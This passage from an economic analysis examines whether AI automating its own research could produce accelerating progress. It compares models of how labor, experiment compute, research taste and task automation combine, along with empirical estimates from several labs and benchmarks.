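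These three ways of counting have different consequences when labor and compute are complements and the chips are fixed:

| Compute input | Formula | When A doubles | Lasting acceleration with σ below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | K | no change | only if β < 0 |
| Experiments at a fixed capability | A × K | doubles | if λ > β |
| Near-frontier experiments | x × K / T | no change | only if β < 0 |

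In the last formula, which comes from Whitfill and Wu, T is training compute and x allows for tests smaller than the full run. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Better software makes both K and T more effective, so it cancels out.

Operations are the easiest of the three to measure. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) combines labor with R&D compute and concludes that AI itself caused less than half of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, compared with METR's earlier estimate of 80%. The lower figure depends on how compute is measured. If Anthropic's training runs grew as fast as its research compute, the number of near-frontier experiments stayed flat, and compute measured by that number would explain none of the acceleration.

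### When software makes experiments cheaper too

Forethought argues that the relevant input is experiments, and that a lab with better algorithms can run more of them on the same chips. An intelligence explosion would then increase both labor and experiments, whereas the usual objection assumes that one input stays fixed.

To see the effect, set K to 1 and let the number of AI researchers rise in proportion to software efficiency, so L = A. The number of experiments is A × K, which also equals A. The CES function becomes:

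R = [a A^ρ + (1 − a) A^ρ]^(1/ρ) = A

The weights add up to 1, so a and ρ both drop out. Putting R = A into Jones's equation gives:

g_A = δ A^λ A^(−β) = δ A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β, whatever the elasticity of substitution σ is. σ matters only when the mix of inputs changes, and here both inputs grow at the same rate. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of software takes 71% as long as the one before, even if labor and experiments are perfect complements.

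This condition is easier to meet than the ones for fixed K, though by less than it seems. If better software reduces the compute an experiment needs, it did so in the past too. Past research effort then grew faster than the number of operations did, and the return to research, r, is lower than estimates based on operations. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, counting experiments at a fixed capability instead of operations raises the growth of the compute input from 3.7-fold to 11-fold a year and lowers r from 0.96 to 0.58.

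Under Cobb-Douglas, the new definition lowers the threshold for r from 1/(1 − a) to 1, but it also lowers the estimate of r by an exactly offsetting amount, so a lab that missed the old threshold misses the new one. When σ is below 1, the new definition removes the ceiling, but acceleration still requires roughly as high a return as it does under Cobb-Douglas.

The compute needed for experiments and the compute needed to run AI researchers may also fall at different rates. Most experiments train models, while AI researchers mostly use compute for inference, so a faster way to generate text would let a lab run more AI researchers without shortening its training runs. The two rates could move closer together if labs use more of their experiment compute for inference, for example to produce training data.

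Suppose the number of experiments rises only as A^s, with s between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits research effort, and lasting acceleration requires sλ > β. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. If the compute needed per experiment falls at the small-scale rate and the compute needed per AI researcher falls at the frontier rate, s is about 0.44, so r has to exceed about 2.3.

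### Two estimates from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ both for operations and for near-frontier experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. With w for the price of labor and p for the price of compute, a cost-minimizing lab with a CES function chooses its inputs so that:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

A regression of compute per employee on relative prices therefore gives σ as its slope. For near-frontier experiments, the price of one experiment is p × T/x, and the equation gains a term:

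ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

The data consist of 27 yearly observations, 11 of them from DeepMind. Headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include all staff. Wages come from financial statements where those exist, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each lab probably used. Both regressions compare each lab with itself over time, so permanent differences between labs don't affect the slope.

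When compute is measured in operations, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. If compute's price halves relative to labor's, a lab will use six times as much compute per employee. When compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, the estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments. The standard errors are 0.66 and 0.42 after allowing for mistakes in the data, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two estimates.

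The estimates differ because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose that over some period the price of compute halves relative to wages, the size of training runs and the amount of research compute both grow tenfold, and staff grow by two thirds. Research compute per employee then rises sixfold, and at half the relative price, spending on compute triples relative to spending on labor. Labs spent relatively more on compute as its price fell, so compute and labor look like substitutes, with σ = 2.6.

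A frontier experiment, however, now takes ten times as many operations, so its price has risen fivefold relative to wages. Spending on experiments relative to labor has still tripled. If labs spend relatively more on experiments as their price rises, they must find them hard to replace with labor, so the two look like complements, with σ = 0.32.

Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks gave similar results:

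| Version | σ, operations | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The version with local wages deals with a possible confounder. If researchers become more productive, their pay may rise and they may also use more compute, which would look like substitution even if prices had no effect. Local wages for skilled workers affect what a lab has to pay, but probably not how it does research.

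The last row needs more caution. Whitfill and Wu call these estimates qualitatively similar to the main ones, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1. That estimate matches a correction that came out of discussion with readers of an early version. The correction divides the price of compute by software efficiency, because better software makes experiments cheaper. This adjustment appears to be incomplete. If better software makes each operation more useful, the lab's useful compute also grows by the same factor, while its spending doesn't change. Relative spending on compute rose while its price fell, which implies a σ above 1 however far the price fell. Adjusting both quantity and price would give a σ of about 1.5, assuming steady trends.

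### Research compute as a fixed third

Whitfill and Wu set research compute to a third of training compute for every lab and year. They acknowledge that this in effect holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so their estimate for those experiments could be badly wrong.

Setting K to T/3 also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so once the regression controls for T, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, at a given level of training compute, a lab had about 1% more staff when labor's relative price was 10% higher. It doesn't show how labs chose their research compute. The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but a close fit is expected when T is on both sides.

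It also weakens an argument against the estimate for operations. Whitfill and Wu point out that if operations were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the slope on prices, but the slope changed a great deal. However, any error in the training compute data enters both sides of the regression, so it could change the slope even if operations were the right input.

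Later evidence on spending shows that one third is far too low. Their method would put the cost of OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, whereas the reports collected by Epoch AI put it at at least $1 billion for 2024. The ratio also seems to differ between companies. Denain and Wu's shares for final training runs imply that the rest of R&D compute cost about 9 times as much as those runs at OpenAI, 7 times as much at Z.ai and 3 times as much at MiniMax.

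For σ, what matters is whether the ratio drifted over time. In the example with tenfold growth in training compute, the result depends on how fast research compute really grew:

| Growth in research compute | σ, operations | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| 10-fold, a constant ratio | 2.6 | 0.32 |
| 20-fold | 3.6 | −0.11 |

If research compute grew more slowly than training runs, both estimates move toward 1 and much of the disagreement disappears. If it grew faster, they move further apart.

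The ratio has not stayed constant since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Research compute relative to the flagship's final run therefore probably grew by more than 80% in a year. Whitfill and Wu's data end before this change, so it doesn't show that the ratio drifted within their sample.

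According to the newest disclosure, less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). The remainder combines experiments with final runs, so the ratio between them is still unknown.

### A decade of scarcer frontier experiments

Forethought uses history to argue against treating near-frontier experiments as the bottleneck. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If those experiments had been a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

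Cunningham and colleagues put growth in training compute at 4- to 5-fold a year and growth in the world's stock of AI chips at about 3.3-fold. If both rates had held for ten years, the number of frontier-size runs possible on all the world's chips would have fallen between 7-fold and 64-fold. With σ near zero, research effort would have fallen by the same factor. Steady progress despite shrinking effort would require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find, and there is little evidence for that.

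The argument also holds under more moderate complementarity. With a = 0.5 and σ = 0.7, a sevenfold drop in experiments would halve research effort even if labor had grown tenfold.

World totals are a weak measure of the compute input because the leading labs' compute has grown faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. Those rates are close to the growth in training compute, so the leading labs may have been able to run about as many near-frontier experiments as before.

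The answer also depends on which models count as the frontier. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. A lab whose compute tripled every year could therefore run more experiments each year at the scale of state-of-the-art models, but fewer at the scale of the largest ones.

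A skeptic could also reply that growing compute hid the shortage. Some algorithms give large gains only in large training runs, so part of the measured progress may have come from training runs getting larger. That part of the progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Forethought also replies that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments, because they could extrapolate from tests that use smaller and smaller fractions of a lab's compute. This would raise x in the formula x × K / T. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, in which case its size affects neither their estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers extrapolate better than humans, x grows as they improve, and the number of useful experiments can rise without more chips.

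The readers who discussed Whitfill and Wu's early version disagreed about how far this applies. One argued that experiments mostly test incremental changes to architecture or data, and that if algorithms get more efficient at both small and large scales, the compute needed for such tests should fall about as fast as the compute needed for AI labor. Another suggested that a lab could stop making its largest model more capable for a while and instead train equally capable models with less and less compute. T would then fall as software improved, so the number of near-frontier experiments would rise in proportion to A, as it does for experiments at a fixed capability. Once the lab had a huge AI workforce, it could use the improved algorithms in one much larger training run.

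Freezing the frontier works only if methods developed on the frozen model still help in a larger one. Evidence that algorithms improve faster at frontier scale than at small scale counts against that condition. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs may have found such algorithms because they were scaling up. A lab with fixed compute would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the scale it has.

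OpenAI's work on GPT-5 gives some support to both sides. New methods for training a model after its main training run let OpenAI match the performance of a much larger model with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Small experiments were enough to discover these methods, so an important advance didn't need the largest possible run. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI couldn't quickly apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time and experiment compute for the necessary tests.

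Cunningham and colleagues call the existing findings on substitution inconclusive and say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. Their cheapest proposal is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. To help determine whether the compute input should measure operations or near-frontier experiments, the survey would also have to specify whether the lab's largest training run doubles too. If near-frontier experiments are the right measure, doubling both research compute and the largest run would not change the pace of research.

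## Turning copies, speed and skill into effective research labor

The labor input, L, is as hard to define as the compute input. A lab with AI researchers can run more copies of them, run each copy faster or train better ones, and a production function needs one number that covers all of this. Most models start by counting copies, as Whitfill and Wu do:

copies = A × inference compute / compute per worker

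Chan and colleagues note that even the current pace of efficiency gains would increase a fully automated research workforce 100-fold. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of that pace, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, which cover all AI software and not only pretraining. The 100-fold increase would take 3.7 years at the first rate and two years at the second.

### Many workers or fast ones

A hundred copies working in parallel get less done than one worker who thinks a hundred times as fast, because they repeat each other's work and wait for each other's results. The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, accounts for this by raising coding labor to a power of about 0.5. A hundred copies then count as 100^0.5 = 10, or one worker thinking ten times as fast.

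This discount applies to labor before it is combined with compute, while the parallelization exponent λ in Jones's equation applies to research effort as a whole. A modeler who applies both in full may count the same duplication twice. The AI Futures Model avoids this by setting λ to 1.

Forethought's scenario of 900 times the cognitive labor has 30 copies per employee, each 30 times as fast. If the number of copies is discounted with an exponent of 0.5, the 30 copies count as 5.5 workers, and their speed raises the total to 164. If the lab instead ran 900 copies per employee at human speed, they would count as only 30 workers.

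The discount for parallel work can also change which input looks scarce. In METR's simplified version of the AI Futures Model, the number of human and AI coders grows faster than compute in the average simulation, so compute per coder falls. After the discount, effective labor grows more slowly than compute.

In a model with an exponent of 0.5, a lab could still reach any research speed by adding enough copies. Trammell rules this out by limiting what coordination tools can absorb. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

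If a lab's current tools can coordinate at most 10,000 copies, running a million gets no more done than running 10,000. With an exponent of 0.5 on the number of copies, the million would instead get ten times as much done.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything existing ones know, without training or onboarding, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell thinks this could raise the limit a lot, but only once. Copies of one model also tend to share the same biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a small group of people who think differently from one another. Nobody has measured the limit, but it applies to the number of workers, so a lab could still get more from the same number of copies by making each one better.

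### Skill as a multiplier

Cunningham and colleagues add skill to the count of copies. Their number of effective researchers is:

N = K_inf × C^γ

K_inf is inference compute and C is capability, defined as e^ECI. ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's score for general ability. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, each additional ECI point makes a copy 16–35% more valuable.

By the estimates they cite, doubling effective training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. That multiplies N by 2.0 to 3.9, so using a doubling of software efficiency to train a better model is worth at least as much as running twice as many copies of the old one. This supports Eth and Davidson's decision to raise their estimate of r for gains in capability. But the range for γ is weak evidence, because it comes from a 2023 analysis of how training compute trades off against inference compute and combines two studies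 that used different tasks and model generations.

Under the cost-share rule, if a lab spends 30% of its research budget on running AI researchers, making them 1% more effective raises research effort by 0.3%. One ECI point makes them 15–30% more effective, so at that share it raises research effort by 4.5–9%. Suppose the return to research, r, is 1, so that each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. Acceleration is then self-sustaining only if the 4.5 points gained from one doubling also double research effort, which requires a gain of 0.154 (ln 2 ÷ 4.5), or about 15%, per point. Cunningham and colleagues use this threshold and estimate the actual effect at about 0.09 per point, based on reported productivity gains.

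Tadepalli objects to any formula in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Jones's equation, for example, implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The formula for N has the same problem because it treats one copy of a model that scores 20 points higher as equal to between 20 and 400 copies of the weaker model, even if the weaker model could never have had the stronger one's ideas. Tadepalli's own model avoids this by separating the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it supplies.

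The objection is strongest against long extrapolations, because a constant γ may be accurate enough from one model to the next but badly wrong over 20 points. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood, and their test for acceleration requires only the effect of one more point at today's level.

### The AI Futures Model's research block

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI into a number of parallel workers. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste, the skill of choosing, designing and interpreting experiments. The AI Futures Model therefore separates taste from coding and calculates research effort in steps:

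| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Coding labor | CES function of the labor on each coding task, with ρ = −2 |
| Serial coding labor | Coding labor to the power 0.5 |
| Discounted compute | Experiment compute to the power 0.65 |
| Experiment throughput | CES function of serial coding labor and discounted compute, with ρ = −0.155 |
| Research effort, R | Research taste × experiment throughput |
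| Software progress | dA/dt = R A^(1−β) |

The model adds human and AI labor on each coding task, and AI contributes nothing to tasks it can't yet do. A ρ of −2 makes the tasks strong complements. If AI supplied unlimited labor for half of them and the human coders moved to the other half, total coding labor would be 2.8 times as large. The discount for parallel work reduces that to 1.7 times.

Throughput is the number of useful experiments the lab completes. The range of 2 to 201 for the ceiling on coding labor applies to this step. With equal weights and fixed compute, a thousandfold rise in coding labor makes throughput 4.5 times as high. Without the discount for parallel work, it would be 13 times as high. Setting ρ to zero while keeping the discount would only raise the gain from 4.5 to 5.6. For an increase of this size, the discount's exponent of 0.5 therefore matters much more than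 the exact value of ρ, although ρ gets most of the attention.

Research taste then multiplies throughput. The median researcher has a taste of 1 and someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles. AIs replace the researchers they surpass, and the lab's taste is the average over the researchers who remain. Better AI taste therefore helps little at first and much more once AI surpasses most of the staff. This average probably gives too little weight to the best few people, who set the direction for everyone else.

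Taste can make progress accelerate by itself. Hold coding labor and all compute fixed, and let m be the number of doublings in taste for each doubling of effective compute. Taste is then proportional to A^m, and the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to:

A^m × A^(−β) = A^(m−β)

Growth accelerates if m is greater than β, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Neither the compute weight a nor ρ appears in this condition because taste multiplies the result of the CES function from outside. If taste were instead part of L, inside the function, a negative ρ would cap what it could achieve with fixed compute. Much of the disagreement about compute bottlenecks therefore depends on where a modeler puts taste. The case for putting it outside is that a better choice of experiments makes each one more valuable, however few the lab can run.

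With the December 2025 parameters, 38% of simulations met the condition. In the median case, each doubling of research speed from taste alone would take 20% longer than the one before, which means m is about 0.8 times β. In 17% of simulations, each doubling took less than 70% as long as the one before. Progress is faster in the full model than from taste alone, because compute keeps growing and coding keeps improving.

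The estimate of m is mostly guesswork. The AI Futures Project based it on how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other skills. The model also extends the human scale far beyond any human. In the model, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 45 times as much out of each experiment, and that can't be tested with data on people. Researchers may acquire taste largely by seeing how experiments turn out. In that case, a shortage of compute would slow the growth of taste, and m would be lower when compute is fixed.

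### A direct measurement of taste

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of research taste directly. They gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, kept secret so that solutions can't end up in training data. In a separate example that they published, the task is to select training text in nine languages that gives a small language model the lowest prediction error.

The model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same in every run, writes the code and runs the experiments, so differences in coding skill don't affect the score. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per problem, and used their best attempt on each problem as the baseline.

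Taste can be expressed as a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Of the 20 models tested, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

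Final scores improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the expert's every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right if extra compute adds little to a score late in a run, because even a small lead in score then equals many hours of compute. The hours saved matter to a lab that is short of compute, but the multiplier is weaker evidence of whether AI can reach results that people can't.

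One of the experiments comes close to testing whether labor can replace compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments and found that its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, while total cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the longer thinking may have had no effect.

The problems are easier to score than most research at a leading lab. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to rule out chance. The benchmark also doesn't test the ability to choose which problems to work on. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did the experts' solutions, so the lack of new components is better explained by the limits of one chip and 40 hours than by a gap between AI and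 people.

### What faster growth in taste does to two forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, using parameters that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project chose in August 2026. With those parameters, taste doubles about every 8 ECI points. Replacing that figure with the 4.6 points from *TasteVal* raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

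The size of the change makes sense. If doubling effective compute adds 4.5 points and taste doubles every 4.6 points, then m is about 1, and taste alone produces acceleration for almost any β below 1. METR's simplified model uses β values from 0.3 to 1.

The second forecast is that of Cunningham and colleagues, who had left taste for later work. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experiment compute 0.151 more effective per ECI point, in the same units as the threshold of 0.154. In a fully automated lab, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

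0.151 × (share spent on experiments) + γ × (share spent on AI researchers) > 0.154

Suppose the lab spends 70% of its research budget on experiments and 30% on AI researchers. Without the first term, acceleration would require γ to exceed 0.51, far above the estimated range of 0.15 to 0.3, but with that term 0.16 is enough. This result depends on full automation. If a third of the budget still goes to people, γ has to be in the upper half of its range, and acceleration is impossible once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

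Jaffe and Sherburn call both results naive extrapolations. Both assume that taste grows as fast in a lab's real research as it does on one chip, and the AI Futures result also assumes that the untested parts of taste improve as fast as the tested parts. The trend is less than a year old, and the 95% interval for points per doubling is 3.1 to 8.8. At 8.8 points, the lab in the example would need a γ of 0.33, which is outside the range. Even with this uncertainty, a measured rate is a better basis for m than judgment alone.

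### From eight times the code to research speed

AI also adds to effective labor at labs where people still do the research. Kwa estimated the size of this effect from code per contributor at Anthropic, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Kwa's simplest calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work. With a Cobb-Douglas function for the two kinds of work, each researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Research also needs compute, so Kwa applies Redwood Research's labor exponent of 0.55. Research overall then goes 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Redwood's exponent is for people who work faster, and METR's exponents for additional people, which are at most 0.35, would give no more than 1.44.

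The estimate of 2.83 barely changes with σ, but the explanation behind it does:

| σ between coding and other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend the time they save on coding on other work, so only an enormous speedup could explain eight times the code. A σ of 0.3 would imply that Anthropic's researchers spend just 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible. Anthropic could narrow the range further by recording how its staff spend their time. This σ describes substitution between tasks within a researcher's job, so it isn't evidence about how well labor replaces compute.

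The larger uncertainty is whether eight times as much code is eight times as valuable. AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code more than on important code, and adjusting for that lowers the estimate of researcher output to between 2.33 and 2.66 times the old level. AI may also write more lines for the same task. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Correcting for both effects lowers the estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08 times the old level.

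Some of the new code may be barely useful, such as a web page for watching an AI agent work, which nobody would have built by hand. Researchers may also write more code than is good for their research because coding with AI is fun. However, if AI made their other work just 1.3 times as fast, the first estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa's central estimate is that researchers become about 2.5 times as productive, which corresponds to research going 1.66 times as fast. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. With the same exponents and no more compute, researchers would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research. If compute also grew eightfold over the same period, research would go about five times as fast, with slightly more of the gain coming from compute than from researchers.

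## Research as many tasks, some automated and some not

Task-based models split production into many tasks and let machines take them over one at a time. This lets them reflect that AI speeds up coding far more than the rest of a researcher's work, which a model with a single figure for research labor can't do. Economists first used task-based models to study automation in the wider economy, and later applied them to research.

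In a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, people do each task until someone automates it, and then machines can do it. Total output is a Cobb-Douglas function of the tasks, so if machines do a share f of them, M machines and H people produce an amount proportional to M^f H^(1−f). Automation therefore raises the exponent on machines. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) explains why this doesn't fit history. An economy can keep building machines, so growth and the machines' share of income should both have risen as automation spread, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century.

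They therefore used a CES function in which tasks are complements. Applied to research, with H for human researchers and M for AI labor in researcher-equivalents, it becomes:

R = [f (M/f)^ρ + (1 − f) (H/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here σ, and therefore ρ, describes how easily the output of one task can replace that of another. The formula leaves out experiment compute for now. AI labor is spread evenly across the automated tasks, and human labor is spread evenly across the rest.

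When f rises from 0.5 to 0.75, each remaining human task gets twice as many people, while each automated task gets a third less AI labor. Automation therefore has the same effect as adding people and removing machines, a result that Aghion and colleagues call surprising. Automation helps only if each automated task gets at least as much machine labor as each human task gets human labor, a condition given by Trammell and Korinek (2023) in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. Otherwise people should keep doing some of the automated tasks, and research effort is H + M.

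### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow growth, such as many services, expand. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As the fast industries' products get cheaper, people buy only a little more of them, so most spending moves to whatever hasn't become cheaper. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and colleagues put it.

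The same can happen inside a lab. Suppose AI does half the tasks and accounts for half the research budget, with σ = 0.61. If AI labor becomes 100 times cheaper while wages stay the same, AI's share of the budget falls to 14%. By the cost-share rule, a further 1% gain in AI productivity then raises research effort by only 0.14%, compared with 0.5% at the start.

Automating more tasks has the opposite effect, moving spending back to machines. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth is steady, and the machines' share of income levels off at about a third. People earn the rest, even though they end up doing almost none of the tasks.

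### Amdahl's limit and the people AI frees

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the simplest limit on what partial automation can do. Suppose a project takes a year, and AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast. The project now takes 1 − f + f/s years, so the speedup is:

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

As s grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f). If AI does 90% of the work instantly, a one-year project still takes a tenth of a year, so research can go at most ten times as fast.

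This assumes that researchers spend the time they save on the remaining tasks, of this project or the next. In the CES version, 90% automation puts ten times as many people on each remaining task. If AI labor is unlimited, its term in the formula vanishes, and the ceiling on research effort, relative to the same staff without AI, is:

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

If people can't switch tasks, each remaining task keeps its original staff and the exponent falls to σ/(1 − σ). With 90% of tasks automated, the ceilings are:

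| σ between tasks | People move to the remaining tasks | People can't move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.61 | 366 | 37 |

Letting people move to the remaining tasks always raises the ceiling by a factor of 1/(1 − f), or ten here, because each of those tasks then gets that many times more people. Amdahl's limit of 10 appears twice in the table, so economists can link Amdahl's law to different values of σ. In METR's simplified model, the limit comes from zero substitution between tasks (σ = 0) with people free to move, but it also follows from σ = 0.5 if people can't move.

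The 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation in the whole economy, which has versions with and without workers moving between tasks. In the version without movement, each worker can do only one task and can't switch after AI takes it over. Epoch AI calls this assumption extremely conservative. It probably is for human researchers, since someone who no longer has to write code can spend more time choosing experiments, though they may not be as good at it.

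A lab needs a great deal of AI labor to get near the higher ceiling. With 90% of tasks automated, σ = 0.61 and AI labor worth 100 times the human staff, research effort is 68 times its original level if people move to the remaining tasks and 21 times if they don't. With AI labor worth 1,000 times the staff, the figures are 207 and 32.

### Experiments as tasks that labor can't do

Experiments need chips, and researchers whom AI frees from coding can't replace those chips, so the lower ceiling applies to compute-heavy tasks. If these tasks have weight a, compute is fixed, and labor is unlimited, research effort can't exceed (1/a)^(σ/(1−σ)). This is the CES ceiling a^(1/ρ) from the model of labor and compute, with the share of compute-heavy tasks in place of the compute weight.

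That share should be measured by cost, not by the number of steps in a project. In the example of the researcher who trained six small models, the training runs were one step among several but may have cost more than all the others combined. With σ = 0.61, the ceiling is 37 if compute-heavy tasks make up 10% of costs, 3.0 if they make up half, and 1.7 if they make up 70%, the rough figure from lab budgets. A model that assumes 90% of *human* tasks are automated but ignores the cost of experiments can therefore greatly overstate how fast research can go.

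A lab can move some compute from other uses to experiments, but this is a one-time gain. Inference used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, so stopping inference entirely would only have doubled the compute for R&D.

### Doing more tasks or doing the same ones better

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, compares AI becoming able to do more tasks with AI getting better at the tasks it already does. In his model, a lab with a fixed budget buys labor and machines at given prices. Machines include AI, telescopes, centrifuges and other equipment. The lab can use money saved on cheap tasks to fund slow ones, which has the same effect as people moving between tasks.

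About a third of ordinary research spending goes to things other than labor. With σ = 0.5, making all the machines infinitely productive would speed up research 2.25-fold. If AI could improve only half of the machine tasks, and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges stayed the same, the speedup would be 1.44-fold.

Taking over human tasks raises this ceiling much more:

| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Speedup with infinitely productive machines |
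|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that produces a tenfold speedup. Machines can't achieve this until they take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however productive they are. If they took over 60% of the tasks, they would have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80%, about ten times. Even highly capable AI in a data center therefore wouldn't transform a field in which most of the work has to happen elsewhere.

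His choice of σ = 0.5 rests partly on an earlier study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Tasks were complements in all of them, and the median estimate of ρ was about −1, which corresponds to σ = 0.5. But the study used differences between people, not machines, so it is indirect evidence about AI.

He also points out that a computer can invert a large matrix in a minute, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the same example and adds that people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The example shows that speeding up one task isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence about σ. If matrix inversion made up 1% of the cost of economics, a millionfold speedup would raise output by only 15% even under Cobb-Douglas,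 which puts no ceiling on the gains from speeding up one task.

Benjamin Jones expects AI's effects on research to differ by field. Extremely capable AI could multiply progress in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly because experiments are a large part of the work. The tasks in AI research resemble those in software design, but much of the budget goes to experiments, as in particle physics. If labor is only 30% of costs and σ is 0.5, infinitely productive AI labor would double the pace of research at a lab that can spend the savings on more chips. If compute is fixed, the pace would rise 1.4-fold.

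### A forecast with eight parameters

Kwa's simplified model for METR combines Amdahl's law with the other input, compute. In the notation used here, it is:

dA/dt = [H/(1 − f)]^p K^q A^(1−β)

H/(1 − f) is the number of people on each unautomated task, K is compute, and p and q are the exponents on labor and compute. AI does the automated tasks so fast that they never delay research.

The share f of AI research that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. Kwa assumes that this share was 25–50% in January 2026, which by Amdahl's law makes researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive. Raising the share from 50% to 73% requires multiplying effective compute by 4.5 to 67. Later, each halving of the remaining human work requires multiplying it by 2.8 to 18.

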